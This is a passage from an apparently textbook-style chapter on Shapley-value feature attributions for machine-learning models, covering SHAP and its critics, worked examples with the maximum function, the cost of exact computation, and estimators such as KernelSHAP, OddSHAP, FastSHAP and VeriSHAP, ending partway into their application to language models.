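The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with introducing Shapley values as explanations of single predictions. The features are the players, and the value of a coalition is the change in the average prediction when its members become known:

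$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big]$$

The features in $S$ keep their actual values $x_S$, and the others, $X_{\bar{S}}$, are drawn from a replacement distribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used one in which all values of a feature are equally likely. By the efficiency axiom, the weights add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average prediction.

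The formula comes from splitting $v$ into a contribution from each feature and each combination of features, then dividing every combination's contribution equally among its members. For 1 OR 1, knowing either value raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, so each contributes 1/4 alone. Knowing both also raises it by only 1/4, so the combination must contribute −1/4 to correct the double counting. Each value takes half of that correction, so its weight is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

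Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named these weights SHAP values and gave a second justification for them. They noted that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of a constant and one weight per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only such weights that satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the prediction, and missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get a weight of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's weight does not fall.

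The proof applies once the user has chosen what happens to removed features.

### The maximum, worked twice

The example with the maximum shows how much this choice matters. The table gives the average output for each coalition, first with the removed features set to 0 and then with each independently set to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Known features | Others set to 0 | Others tossed |
|---|---|---|
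| None | 0 | 7/8 |
| $x_1$ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ = 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Any two, or all three | 1 | 1 |

When removed features are set to 0, whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which match the weights from contextual PDA.

With coin tosses, the features add these amounts:

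| Order of joining | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 | −1/8 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 0 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average** | **1/12** | **1/12** | **−1/24** |

The three values add up to 1/8, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 7/8. They are small because seven of the eight possible inputs give an output of 1.

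The third feature gets a negative value because of the orders in which it comes first. When no features are known, learning that $x_3$ is 0 rules out one way for the output to be 1 and lowers the average output from 7/8 to 3/4. If $x_1$ or $x_2$ is already known, $x_3$ adds nothing. So $x_3$ counts slightly against the class, even though changing it would not change the output for this input. If removed features are set to 0 instead, $x_3$ does not get a negative value, because it is already 0.

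The table below compares the methods on this example and on the row 1, 0, 1, 1 of Robnik-Šikonja's table. All the comparisons use coin tosses and measure differences between probabilities.

| Method | Maximum at (1, 1, 0) | Odd number of ones |
|---|---|---|
| PDA | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Contextual PDA | 1/8, 1/8, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/12, 1/12, −1/24 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0 |

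Only the Shapley value gives credit both to features that can replace each other and to features that work only together, without crediting the irrelevant fourth column. But computing it requires the average output for every coalition of features.

### Reporting interactions separately

Blücher and Strodthoff, who call their version of PDA PredDiff, keep the removal of single features and add separate terms for interactions. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is unknown, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when $i$ and $j$ are unknown together. The joint effect of the two is the part that their separate effects don't account for:

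$$J_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

For 1 OR 1, both separate effects are zero, but removing both values lowers the output by 1/4, so the joint effect is 1/4. A user who sees all three numbers can tell that removing either value alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it. In the example with the maximum, $x_1$ and $x_2$ also have a joint effect of 1/4, while $x_3$ has no joint effect with either of them.

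Another way to divide the same change is to measure each feature's effect while the other is unknown. For 1 OR 1, this gives 1/4 for each value and −1/4 for the interaction, the same contributions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated. The Shapley value divides the −1/4 between the two features, whereas PredDiff leaves it as a separate number. Blücher and Strodthoff therefore reject the criticism that PDA treats both values as irrelevant, because it does so only if the user looks at the single-feature weights and ignores the interaction.

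When the model is a classifier, two features that are merely correlated can appear to interact, so Blücher and Strodthoff draw each feature's replacement independently. This produces some unrealistic inputs, but they expect these to matter less than the replacement model's errors.

PredDiff's single-feature weights do not have to sum to any particular value. Blücher and Strodthoff regard this as an advantage because the user doesn't have to choose a reference prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the weights equal the Shapley values.

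PredDiff was compared with Shapley values in experiments on random forests. These models combine many decision trees, and a specialised program can compute Shapley values for them quickly. The first forest learned an artificial function of four independent inputs, two of which interact. PredDiff recovered the shape of each input's contribution and showed the interaction, and its results were qualitatively similar to those based on Shapley values.

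The second forest classified handwritten digits with 95 per cent accuracy. The two approaches again produced similar-looking maps of single-feature weights and interactions. However, PredDiff weighed patches while the Shapley program could only weigh single pixels, and Blücher and Strodthoff say they know of no systematic way to measure the agreement. The experiments therefore show that the two approaches can give similar results, but they do not show which is more accurate.

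Computing Shapley interactions for image networks would have taken too long, so there were none to compare with PredDiff's. When PredDiff was applied to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species, the strongest interactions in five randomly chosen photographs were between the segments with the largest weights. Randomly chosen segments interacted little.

With 200 segments there are 19,900 pairs, so a user has to select which interactions to compute. A user who starts from the single weights can easily miss a pair that interacts without having large ones, like $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example with the maximum. The sign and size of an interaction are also hard to interpret. Blücher and Strodthoff show that "or", "and" and "exclusive or" all produce the same pattern of interactions, apart from a constant factor.

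### Copies, products and people

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that a fair way to divide winnings isn't necessarily a good explanation. One of their objections concerns duplicate features. Suppose a model computes A OR B, both values are 1, and the replacements are fair coin tosses. Each feature then gets a weight of 1/8. If we add a column C that always equals B and use conditional replacement, the weights become 1/12 for each of the three. A loses a third of its credit, and B and C together get 1/6, even though the model's behaviour on real data hasn't changed.

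Kumar and colleagues give the example of a fairness audit in which B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking copy of it. Two auditors who disagree about whether to include C would get different numbers for the same model. In photographs, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, the weights similarly depend on how the user divides the picture into features.

Asymmetric Shapley values are a partial remedy. They average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects, so if B causes C, C gets zero. Kumar and colleagues state that the remaining features then keep the weights they had without C. That depends on how much each order counts. If the three orders with B before C count equally, A still gets 1/12 instead of 1/8.

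They also criticize the additivity axiom, without which the Shapley value would not be unique. They quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Additivity suits models that add up separate effects, but not all models do. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, regardless of the input's size. For the inputs 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each weight is 1/3. This result is defensible because setting any input to its average would make the product zero, but it doesn't show a user which input was unusually large.

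Users may also mistake a positive weight for a reason to increase the feature. Kumar and colleagues imagine a score of $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 with a variance of 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the weight of $x$ is +2. The positive weight might encourage the person to raise $x$ further, which would lower the score.

Comparing an outcome with an average can be unhelpful. People usually want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another, but the average may be an outcome that no input produces, like the 7/8 in the example with the maximum. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood a SHAP analysis but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. These objections concern what people do with the weights, so they also apply to other kinds of feature weight.

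### Weights for features that can't change the label

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to define which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the label, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any one of its features is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

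The first example is a model that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees this output, and $x_3$ is irrelevant because it has no effect when $x_1$ is 1. However, if fair coin tosses set the features that aren't fixed, the Shapley value of $x_3$ is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features are relevant, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

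Huang and Marques-Silva then searched all possible functions of three and four Boolean features by computer and found some in which an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) later proved that such functions exist for any number of Boolean features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest value.

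*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. For the input (1, 1), only $x_1$ is relevant. The average output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with only $x_1$ known and 5/4 with only $x_2$ known. Learning $x_1$ first therefore adds 1/4 and learning it second subtracts 1/4, so its Shapley value is zero, while the irrelevant $x_2$ gets 1/4.

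PDA does better in this case, giving −1/4 to $x_1$ and zero to $x_2$. More generally, an irrelevant feature can't change the label on its own, so PDA always gives it zero when the model outputs only labels. But PDA also gives zero to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example with the maximum, where both are relevant.

Whether these results refute Shapley values depends on what the weight should measure. In the first example, learning that $x_3$ is 1 when nothing else is known raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. The Shapley value counts this increase, which the logical definition ignores. The −1/24 in the example with the maximum arises for the same reason. Someone who wants to know which features could have changed the label will regard such weights as errors, but someone who wants to account for the difference from the average prediction will not.

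The proofs also use small functions built or chosen to demonstrate the problem, and they assume every input is equally likely, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained image networks.

### Changing the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed and suggested that the formula counts coalitions it should ignore. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) keep Shapley's formula and instead blame the value function, which averages the output. They propose several replacements for it, along with a small change to the SHAP program that removes some of the problems and barely slows it down.

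*The Explanation Game* (2025) develops a value function that credits a feature when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. In effect, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example with the maximum, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is sufficient alone, so the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Irrelevant features always get zero, because fixing them never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

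For models with numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues (2026) count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold. A user could apply this rule to class probabilities, but would have to justify the threshold.

These weights are harder to compute. Showing that a set of pixels in a photograph is sufficient means proving that no change to the other pixels would change the label, and averaging over a few samples can't prove this. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva argued that any definition that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast general algorithm, even for certain logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

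The new value function also treats every possible input alike, however improbable, so one unrealistic arrangement of pixels is enough to make a set insufficient. And the weights can't be negative, because fixing another feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient. They can show which features supported the label "cockatoo", but not that the bird's body counted against it.

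## What do Shapley values cost for a deep network, and how is the cost reduced?

Exact Shapley values require the network's average output for each of the $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ features. If a program averages over $M$ replacement samples for each coalition, the number of forward passes is about

$$M \times 2^n$$

With 20 features and 100 samples, computing the Shapley values takes 100 × 1,048,576, or about 105 million, passes, while PDA takes only 2,000. At the speed NVIDIA lists for a vision transformer on an H100 processor, the Shapley values would take nearly six hours per photograph and PDA less than half a second.

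The same network outputs can be used to compute the Shapley values of all 20 features, but each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. The 200 superpixels that Wei and colleagues used form about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ coalitions, far too many for any computer to run the network on.

Shapley values can be computed exactly for small cases. A photograph divided into 16 patches has 65,536 coalitions. Replacing the missing patches with a fixed grey takes one pass per coalition, so an H100 would finish in 13 seconds. Researchers often test faster methods on cases of this size because they can compare the estimates with exact values.

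### Why exact values are hard to compute

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions where any one solution can be checked quickly, such as counting the ways to set $n$ switches so that a logical formula comes out true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and nobody knows a fast method that solves any #P-hard problem in all cases.

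The efficiency axiom links Shapley values to counting, because it requires the weights to add up to the actual output minus the average output. Suppose a network takes $n$ yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if they satisfy a certain formula and 0 otherwise. If fair coin tosses replace the removed features, the average output is the number of satisfying inputs divided by $2^n$. Subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the actual output gives this average, and multiplying by $2^n$ gives the count. A program that quickly computed exact Shapley values for every network could therefore also count satisfying inputs quickly.

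This argument relies on the coin tosses. With a fixed replacement, the output for the empty coalition takes a single pass, so the sum of the weights no longer contains a hidden count, although the program still has to deal with $2^n$ coalitions. The kind of model matters too. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists fast exact methods that exploit the structure of linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

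Hardness results of this kind concern exact answers in the worst case, but users rarely need exact answers or worst-case guarantees. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features, so a random sample of orders can estimate it. If the output is a probability, each change lies between −1 and 1, so the typical error after $m$ random orders is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$. With 10,000 orders it is at most 0.01, regardless of the number of features. Recovering the exact count for 20 switches would require an error below half a millionth, which by the same rule could take more than four trillion orders.

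An error of 0.01 can still be too large. If 200 superpixels share a total change in probability of at most 1, their weights average at most 0.005. Reducing the error to a tenth of that average, 0.0005, could take 4 million orders and 800 million forward passes. These are worst-case figures, and the changes usually vary much less, but the number of passes can still be large enough that researchers look for estimators that are more accurate for the same number of passes.

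### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator is permutation sampling, which Castro and colleagues proposed in 2009. With marginal replacement it works like this:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Replace all of them with the values from another, randomly chosen input, and run the network.
3. Restore the actual values one feature at a time, in the chosen order, and run the network after each step.
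4. Credit each feature with the change in the output at its step.
5. Repeat with new orders and new replacements, and average the credits.

Each order takes $n$ forward passes, because the last step restores the original input, whose output the program already has. With 20 features, 10,000 orders take 200,000 passes, or about 40 seconds on the H100.

This count omits the factor of 100 for replacement samples. The Shapley value averages over both orders and replacements, so the program can sample them together, drawing one replacement per order. This works only if the value function is itself an average, such as the average probability. If a user wants weights in log-odds and follows Blücher and Strodthoff's advice to average probabilities before taking logarithms, the program needs a good estimate of the average for each coalition, which requires the extra samples again.

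Permutation sampling wastes information. A forward pass with ten known features affects the estimated Shapley values of only two features, the last one added and the next one to be added, even though the output depends on all ten and on the absence of the others.

### Fitting a linear model to the coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP values, uses every output to estimate every weight. It treats the coalitions as the rows of a table, with a column for each feature that contains 1 if the feature is known and 0 if not, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Let $v(S)$ be the average output for coalition $S$. The program looks for the weights $\phi_i$ that minimise

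$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Big[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{s(n-s)\binom{n}{s}}$$

while requiring the $\phi_i$ to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, where $N$ contains all the features. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that if the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. This holds even if the features interact and the linear model fits badly.

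The earlier example with the maximum of three inputs is small enough to check by hand. With coin tosses as replacements, the average output is 7/8 for the empty coalition, 3/4 when only $x_3$ is known, and 1 otherwise. With three features, $w$ is 1/6 for both possible sizes, so all six coalitions count equally. Because the weights have to add up to 1/8, the error for a pair of features reduces to the weight of the third feature. The program therefore minimises

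$$\left(\tfrac18 - \phi_1\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac18 - \phi_2\right)^2 + \left(-\tfrac18 - \phi_3\right)^2 + \phi_1^2 + \phi_2^2 + \phi_3^2$$

Without the constraint, the minimum would be at 1/16, 1/16 and −1/16, which add up to 1/16 instead of the required 1/8. Sharing the missing 1/16 equally among the three gives 1/12, 1/12 and −1/24, the Shapley values found earlier by going through all six orders.

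With more features, the weights $w$ are much larger for very small and very large coalitions than for those in between. For 20 features, a coalition of one feature has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten, partly because there are only 20 coalitions of one and 184,756 of ten.

KernelSHAP saves time by fitting its linear regression to only a sample of the coalitions. The estimates approach the Shapley values as the sample grows, but in a small sample, interactions that the linear model can't represent act as noise. LeverageSHAP, a 2025 refinement, uses the same regression but samples every coalition size with equal probability.

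### Why it helps to sample coalitions in pairs

A cheap improvement is to pair each sampled coalition $S$ with its complement $S^c$, the coalition of all the features that $S$ leaves out. Researchers had found that pairing greatly reduces the error, but they could explain this only for simple interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues give a general explanation, which starts by splitting the value function into two parts:

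$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}$$

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, while the odd part changes sign. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values.

To see why, take any order of joining and reverse it. If feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$ in the first order, it joins $T$ in the reversed one, where $T$ contains everything except $S$ and $i$. The complement of $S \cup \{i\}$ is $T$, and the complement of $S$ is $T \cup \{i\}$. In an even game, therefore,

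$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = v(T) - v(T \cup \{i\})$$

which is the opposite of what $i$ adds in the reversed order. The two contributions cancel, and since every order has a reverse, the average is zero. Suppose, for instance, that a game with two features pays 1 when exactly one is known and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature joins first adds 1, the second takes it away again, and both Shapley values are zero.

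When the sample consists of complementary pairs, the regression separates into one problem for the odd part and another for the even part, so the even part can't add noise to the weights. But each pair of outputs gives only one value of the odd part, so the fit has half as many observations. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore don't claim that pairing is always better, although it was in all their tests.

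### Estimators that model the interactions

The remaining noise comes from interactions among three or more features. One remedy is RegressionMSR, which Witter and colleagues introduced in 2025. It fits an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent these interactions, to the sampled coalitions. The trees' exact Shapley values are quick to compute, but they will be wrong wherever the trees differ from the network. RegressionMSR therefore uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the differences between the network and the trees, and adds these to the trees' values. Without this correction, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many coalitions the program runs. If the trees fit well, the differences are small, and so is the sampling error in the correction.

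Another option is to add interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, but their number grows quickly. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues propose, includes only terms that belong to the odd part. For a set of features $T$, its terms have the form

$$\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$$

The term for a set of features $T$ is 1 if the coalition $S$ contains an even number of them, and −1 otherwise. If $T$ has an odd number of members, replacing $S$ with its complement flips the sign, so the term is odd. If $T$ has an even number of members, the term is even and the program can leave it out, so it needs no terms for pairs of features.

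OddSHAP samples coalitions in pairs, fits decision trees to find the most important odd interactions, and then runs the regression with those terms and the single features. It allows one term for every ten evaluations, because too many terms make the regression fit noise. Each evaluation finds the output for one coalition and takes one forward pass with a fixed replacement, or several if the program averages over samples. When there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP returns the trees' Shapley values without correction.

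The table gives the mean squared error of five estimators, in units of $10^{-5}$, with about 100 evaluations per feature (somewhat fewer for the health survey). DistilBERT predicts whether film reviews are positive, and the vision transformer classifies photographs. The third model uses decision trees to make predictions from health survey data.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 words | Vision transformer, 16 patches | Trees, 79 columns |
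|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 350 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 62 |
| Trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 70 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

For the vision transformer, RegressionMSR had a typical error of about 0.003 after 1,705 evaluations, 2.6 per cent of the 65,536 that an exact calculation takes. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so permutation sampling would need about twelve times as many evaluations to reach the same error.

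OddSHAP was slightly less accurate than RegressionMSR on both deep networks at this budget. It did clearly better in the cases with 30 or more features. Those cases all used decision trees, for which exact Shapley values are available. With 10,000 evaluations, adding about 1,000 interaction terms cut the error at least sixfold compared with LeverageSHAP.

Results on trees may not carry over to deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models, but on the vision transformer its error was about 40 times as large. They conclude that such interactions hardly matter in trees but remain strong in deep networks. For a deep network with 100 or 200 superpixels, there are no exact values to check against, so any estimate of how accurate these methods are at that size is an extrapolation.

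### Choosing the next coalition from earlier results

All these estimators choose coalitions by a fixed scheme that takes into account at most their size. If 15 of 20 features turn out to have no effect, the scheme still keeps varying all 20. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier outputs to guide the choice of later coalitions.

ShaplEIG models the outputs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every coalition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that similar coalitions have similar outputs. Each feature that is in only one of two coalitions multiplies their similarity by a factor that the program learns from the data. If a feature seems to have no effect, its factor is close to 1, and the model can predict a coalition's output without the feature from its output with the feature. The program then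 picks the coalition with the highest expected information gain, the one whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values.

In 15 tasks with up to 512 evaluations, ShaplEIG was almost always more accurate than KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR. But refitting its Gaussian process took up to about 2 minutes per step with 16 or fewer features, and up to about 25 minutes with around 100. This is not worthwhile for a fast image network, because an H100 can compute the exact values for 16 patches in 13 seconds. ShaplEIG suits problems where each evaluation is very slow, for example because it requires retraining a model.

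*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea but removes most of the overhead. It models only the odd part, selects coalitions in pairs, and refits its model only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. The overhead fell by a factor of 233 to 1,634, while the error stayed about the same on average. For a model with 101 features and 2,048 evaluations, the overhead fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

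ShapleyOG had the lowest average error across 14 tasks at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. It sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. But other estimators did better on some tasks with 20 or fewer features, and the image and language models in the comparison all had 16 or fewer.

The overhead of careful selection is worthwhile when each evaluation is slow enough. At 0.1 seconds or more per evaluation, ShapleyOG was the most accurate method for a given total time. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner. An H100 needs about 0.02 seconds for 100 passes through a vision transformer, so evaluations with simple replacements fall between these two times. Generative replacements can take longer. With the diffusion model that Ademi and colleagues used to alter whole faces, an average over ten samples would take about 0.35 seconds,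 which is long enough to make careful selection worthwhile.

### Training a second network to give the weights

Every method so far starts afresh with each input. An amortised explainer is a second network that learns to output all the feature weights in one forward pass. The best-known is FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022. If $\Phi_i(x)$ is the weight that the explainer gives feature $i$ of input $x$, training minimises the average of

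$$\Big[v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\Phi_i(x)\Big]^2$$

over training inputs $x$ and random coalitions $S$. This is KernelSHAP's regression with a network supplying the coefficients, and the program draws coalitions in proportion to KernelSHAP's weights. Training therefore needs no Shapley values as examples, only the original network's outputs for random coalitions. A final step adds the same amount to every weight so that the total is correct.

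*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to networks that predict physical quantities such as temperature or airflow. FastSHAP requires every input to have the same features, but these networks accept inputs measured at different sets of points. OperatorSHAP outputs a density over space, and adding up the density over any region gives that region's weight, so one trained explainer can work on both coarse and fine grids.

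Most of the computation goes into training the explainer, before it produces any explanations. For most of their data sets, Stiller and colleagues trained it on 4,220 inputs for up to 300 rounds, with 256 coalitions at each step. If the original network runs on each input with all 256 coalitions, full training takes as many as 324 million runs of that network. After training, each explanation takes one run of the explainer and two of the original network.

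A trained explainer breaks even when the network runs it saves add up to the computation used to train it. When Stiller and colleagues compared OperatorSHAP with sampling estimators set to a similar error, this took 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the physical problem and the estimator. An image explainer would have its own break-even point, but if it fell in the same range, explaining all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set might not be enough to reach it. The count restarts whenever the original network changes. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

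For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the explainer became less accurate as the number of features grew. Its weights differed from the reference weights by about 10 per cent with 64 features, 20 per cent with 256 and 48 per cent with 1,024. The reference weights were themselves estimates, from 300,000 runs per explanation. With 1,024 features, KernelSHAP's weights had almost no correlation with the reference, because its 2,048 runs were too few to estimate so many unknowns. But for air flowing past a cylinder, with 64 features, KernelSHAP was more accurate than the explainer, with an error of 13 per cent after 1,024 runs compared with the explainer's 32 per cent.

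### Errors that the explainer doesn't reveal

Training makes the explainer accurate on average for inputs like those in the training data. Its weights for an unusual input aren't guaranteed to be accurate, and a user can't detect an error by running it again, because it returns the same weights every time. Repeated runs of a sampling estimator show how much its estimates vary, and averaging more runs reduces the error.

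The correct total doesn't show that the individual weights are right either, because the final step forces them to add up to it. If the true weights of two features are 0.5 and 0.1 and the explainer returns 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is still 0.6.

A user who suspects the weights are wrong can recompute them by sampling for some of the inputs, especially those that differ from the training data. This is a clearer test than running the original network on random coalitions and comparing each output with the sum of the known features' weights, because interactions between features cause a mismatch even when the weights are exact. In a simulation of shallow water with 64 features, OperatorSHAP's weights had a correlation of 0.996 with the reference weights but explained only 57 per cent of the variation between coalitions.

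Odd-looking weights may also be correct. In a problem where a pattern just moves sideways, the output at a point should depend only on where the pattern came from, but the explainer gave the largest weight to the point itself. Stiller and colleagues trace this to connections in the original network that pass the local input straight to the output, so the explanation revealed a fault in the network.

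### Guaranteed bounds

Boetius and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to enclose the Shapley value. Their method, VeriSHAP, uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within given limits for a whole range of inputs.

The basic tool is bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range for each unit's value. These ranges always contain every possible value but can be too wide. For example, if two values each lie between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for their difference, even when both are copies of the same input and the difference is always 0. More careful versions carry linear functions through the network instead of plain ranges, which avoids this error wherever the network is linear.

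To bound the Shapley value of feature $i$, the program groups the coalitions of the other features into branches. For each branch $B$, bound propagation gives a lower limit $\underline{\Delta}_B$ and an upper limit $\overline{\Delta}_B$ on what $i$ can add to any coalition in it. If $\Lambda_B$ is the total Shapley weight of the branch, then

$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\underline{\Delta}_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\overline{\Delta}_B$$

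The program begins with a single branch. To tighten the bounds, it picks a branch and another feature, and separates the coalitions that contain this feature from those that don't. If a branch fixes the status of $s$ features, $r$ of them as known, its weight is

$$\Lambda_B = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

so the program never has to list the coalitions.

In the example with the maximum, $x_1$ adds 1/8 to the empty coalition, 1/4 if only $x_3$ is known, and nothing if $x_2$ is known. With perfect limits for each branch, the bounds on its Shapley value develop as follows:

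| Branches | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All coalitions together | 0 | 1/4 |
| Split by whether $x_2$ is known | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Branch without $x_2$ split again by $x_3$ | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The first split proves that $x_1$ counts in favour of the class, so a user who only wants the sign of its Shapley value can stop there. The branch with $x_2$ never needs splitting, because $x_1$ adds the same amount, zero, to every coalition in it.

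In the worst case, the program has to split until every branch contains one coalition, which again takes exponential time. For a linear model, it finishes in the first round. Networks with ReLU layers are piecewise linear, so a few splits may be enough if each branch falls within one linear piece. In tests on tables and images, Boetius and colleagues report handling orders of magnitude more coalitions than earlier exact methods could. They describe this as a first step and recommend using the bounds to check sampling estimators on networks that previously had no exact values available. Bound propagation needs the network's parameters, so a user who can only submit inputs and read probabilities still has to rely on sampling.

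## How are the methods applied to text and language models?

PDA and the Shapley estimators need only a number for each altered input, so they work on text as well as photographs. The user still has to choose what counts as a feature, how to remove it and which number to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists choosing the features, choosing the prediction and the computation required for a forward pass among the main difficulties with large language models.

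A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole document in the prompt. If the model sorts reviews into positive and negative, the prediction is a class probability, as for photographs. If it writes text, the prediction can be the probability of the next token or of an entire answer. For an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and a prompt $C$, this is the product

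$$p(R \mid C) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(r_j \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

Because the answer already exists, the program doesn't have to generate it again. One forward pass over the altered prompt and the original answer gives all the factors.

The probability of a long answer is tiny because it is the product of the token probabilities. With 50 tokens at a probability of 0.8 each, it is about 0.000014. All other answers together then have a probability of almost 1, so the log-odds and the log-probability are practically equal. The choice between a difference of log-odds and a difference of information therefore hardly matters for long answers, but it does for a label or a one-word answer.

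Deleting a word can break the grammar. Removing the first word of "Nobody disliked the film" leaves "disliked the film", and the output then changes partly because the sentence is ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a special marker has the same drawback as painting an image patch grey, since the replacement itself can affect the output.

### Drawing replacements from a masked language model

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this effect can be. A classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the marker that pads short texts lowered the probability to 0.890. Measured as the change in log-odds, the comma's weight is 2.5 bits.

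To address this, they use PDA with a better replacement distribution. They hide a token and use BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps, to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They then put each candidate token in the gap, run the classifier, and apply PDA's formula with BERT's probabilities.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was surprisingly good" a positive probability of 0.95, and BERT proposes four words for the last position:

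| Last word | BERT's probability | Positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| funny | 0.20 | 0.90 |
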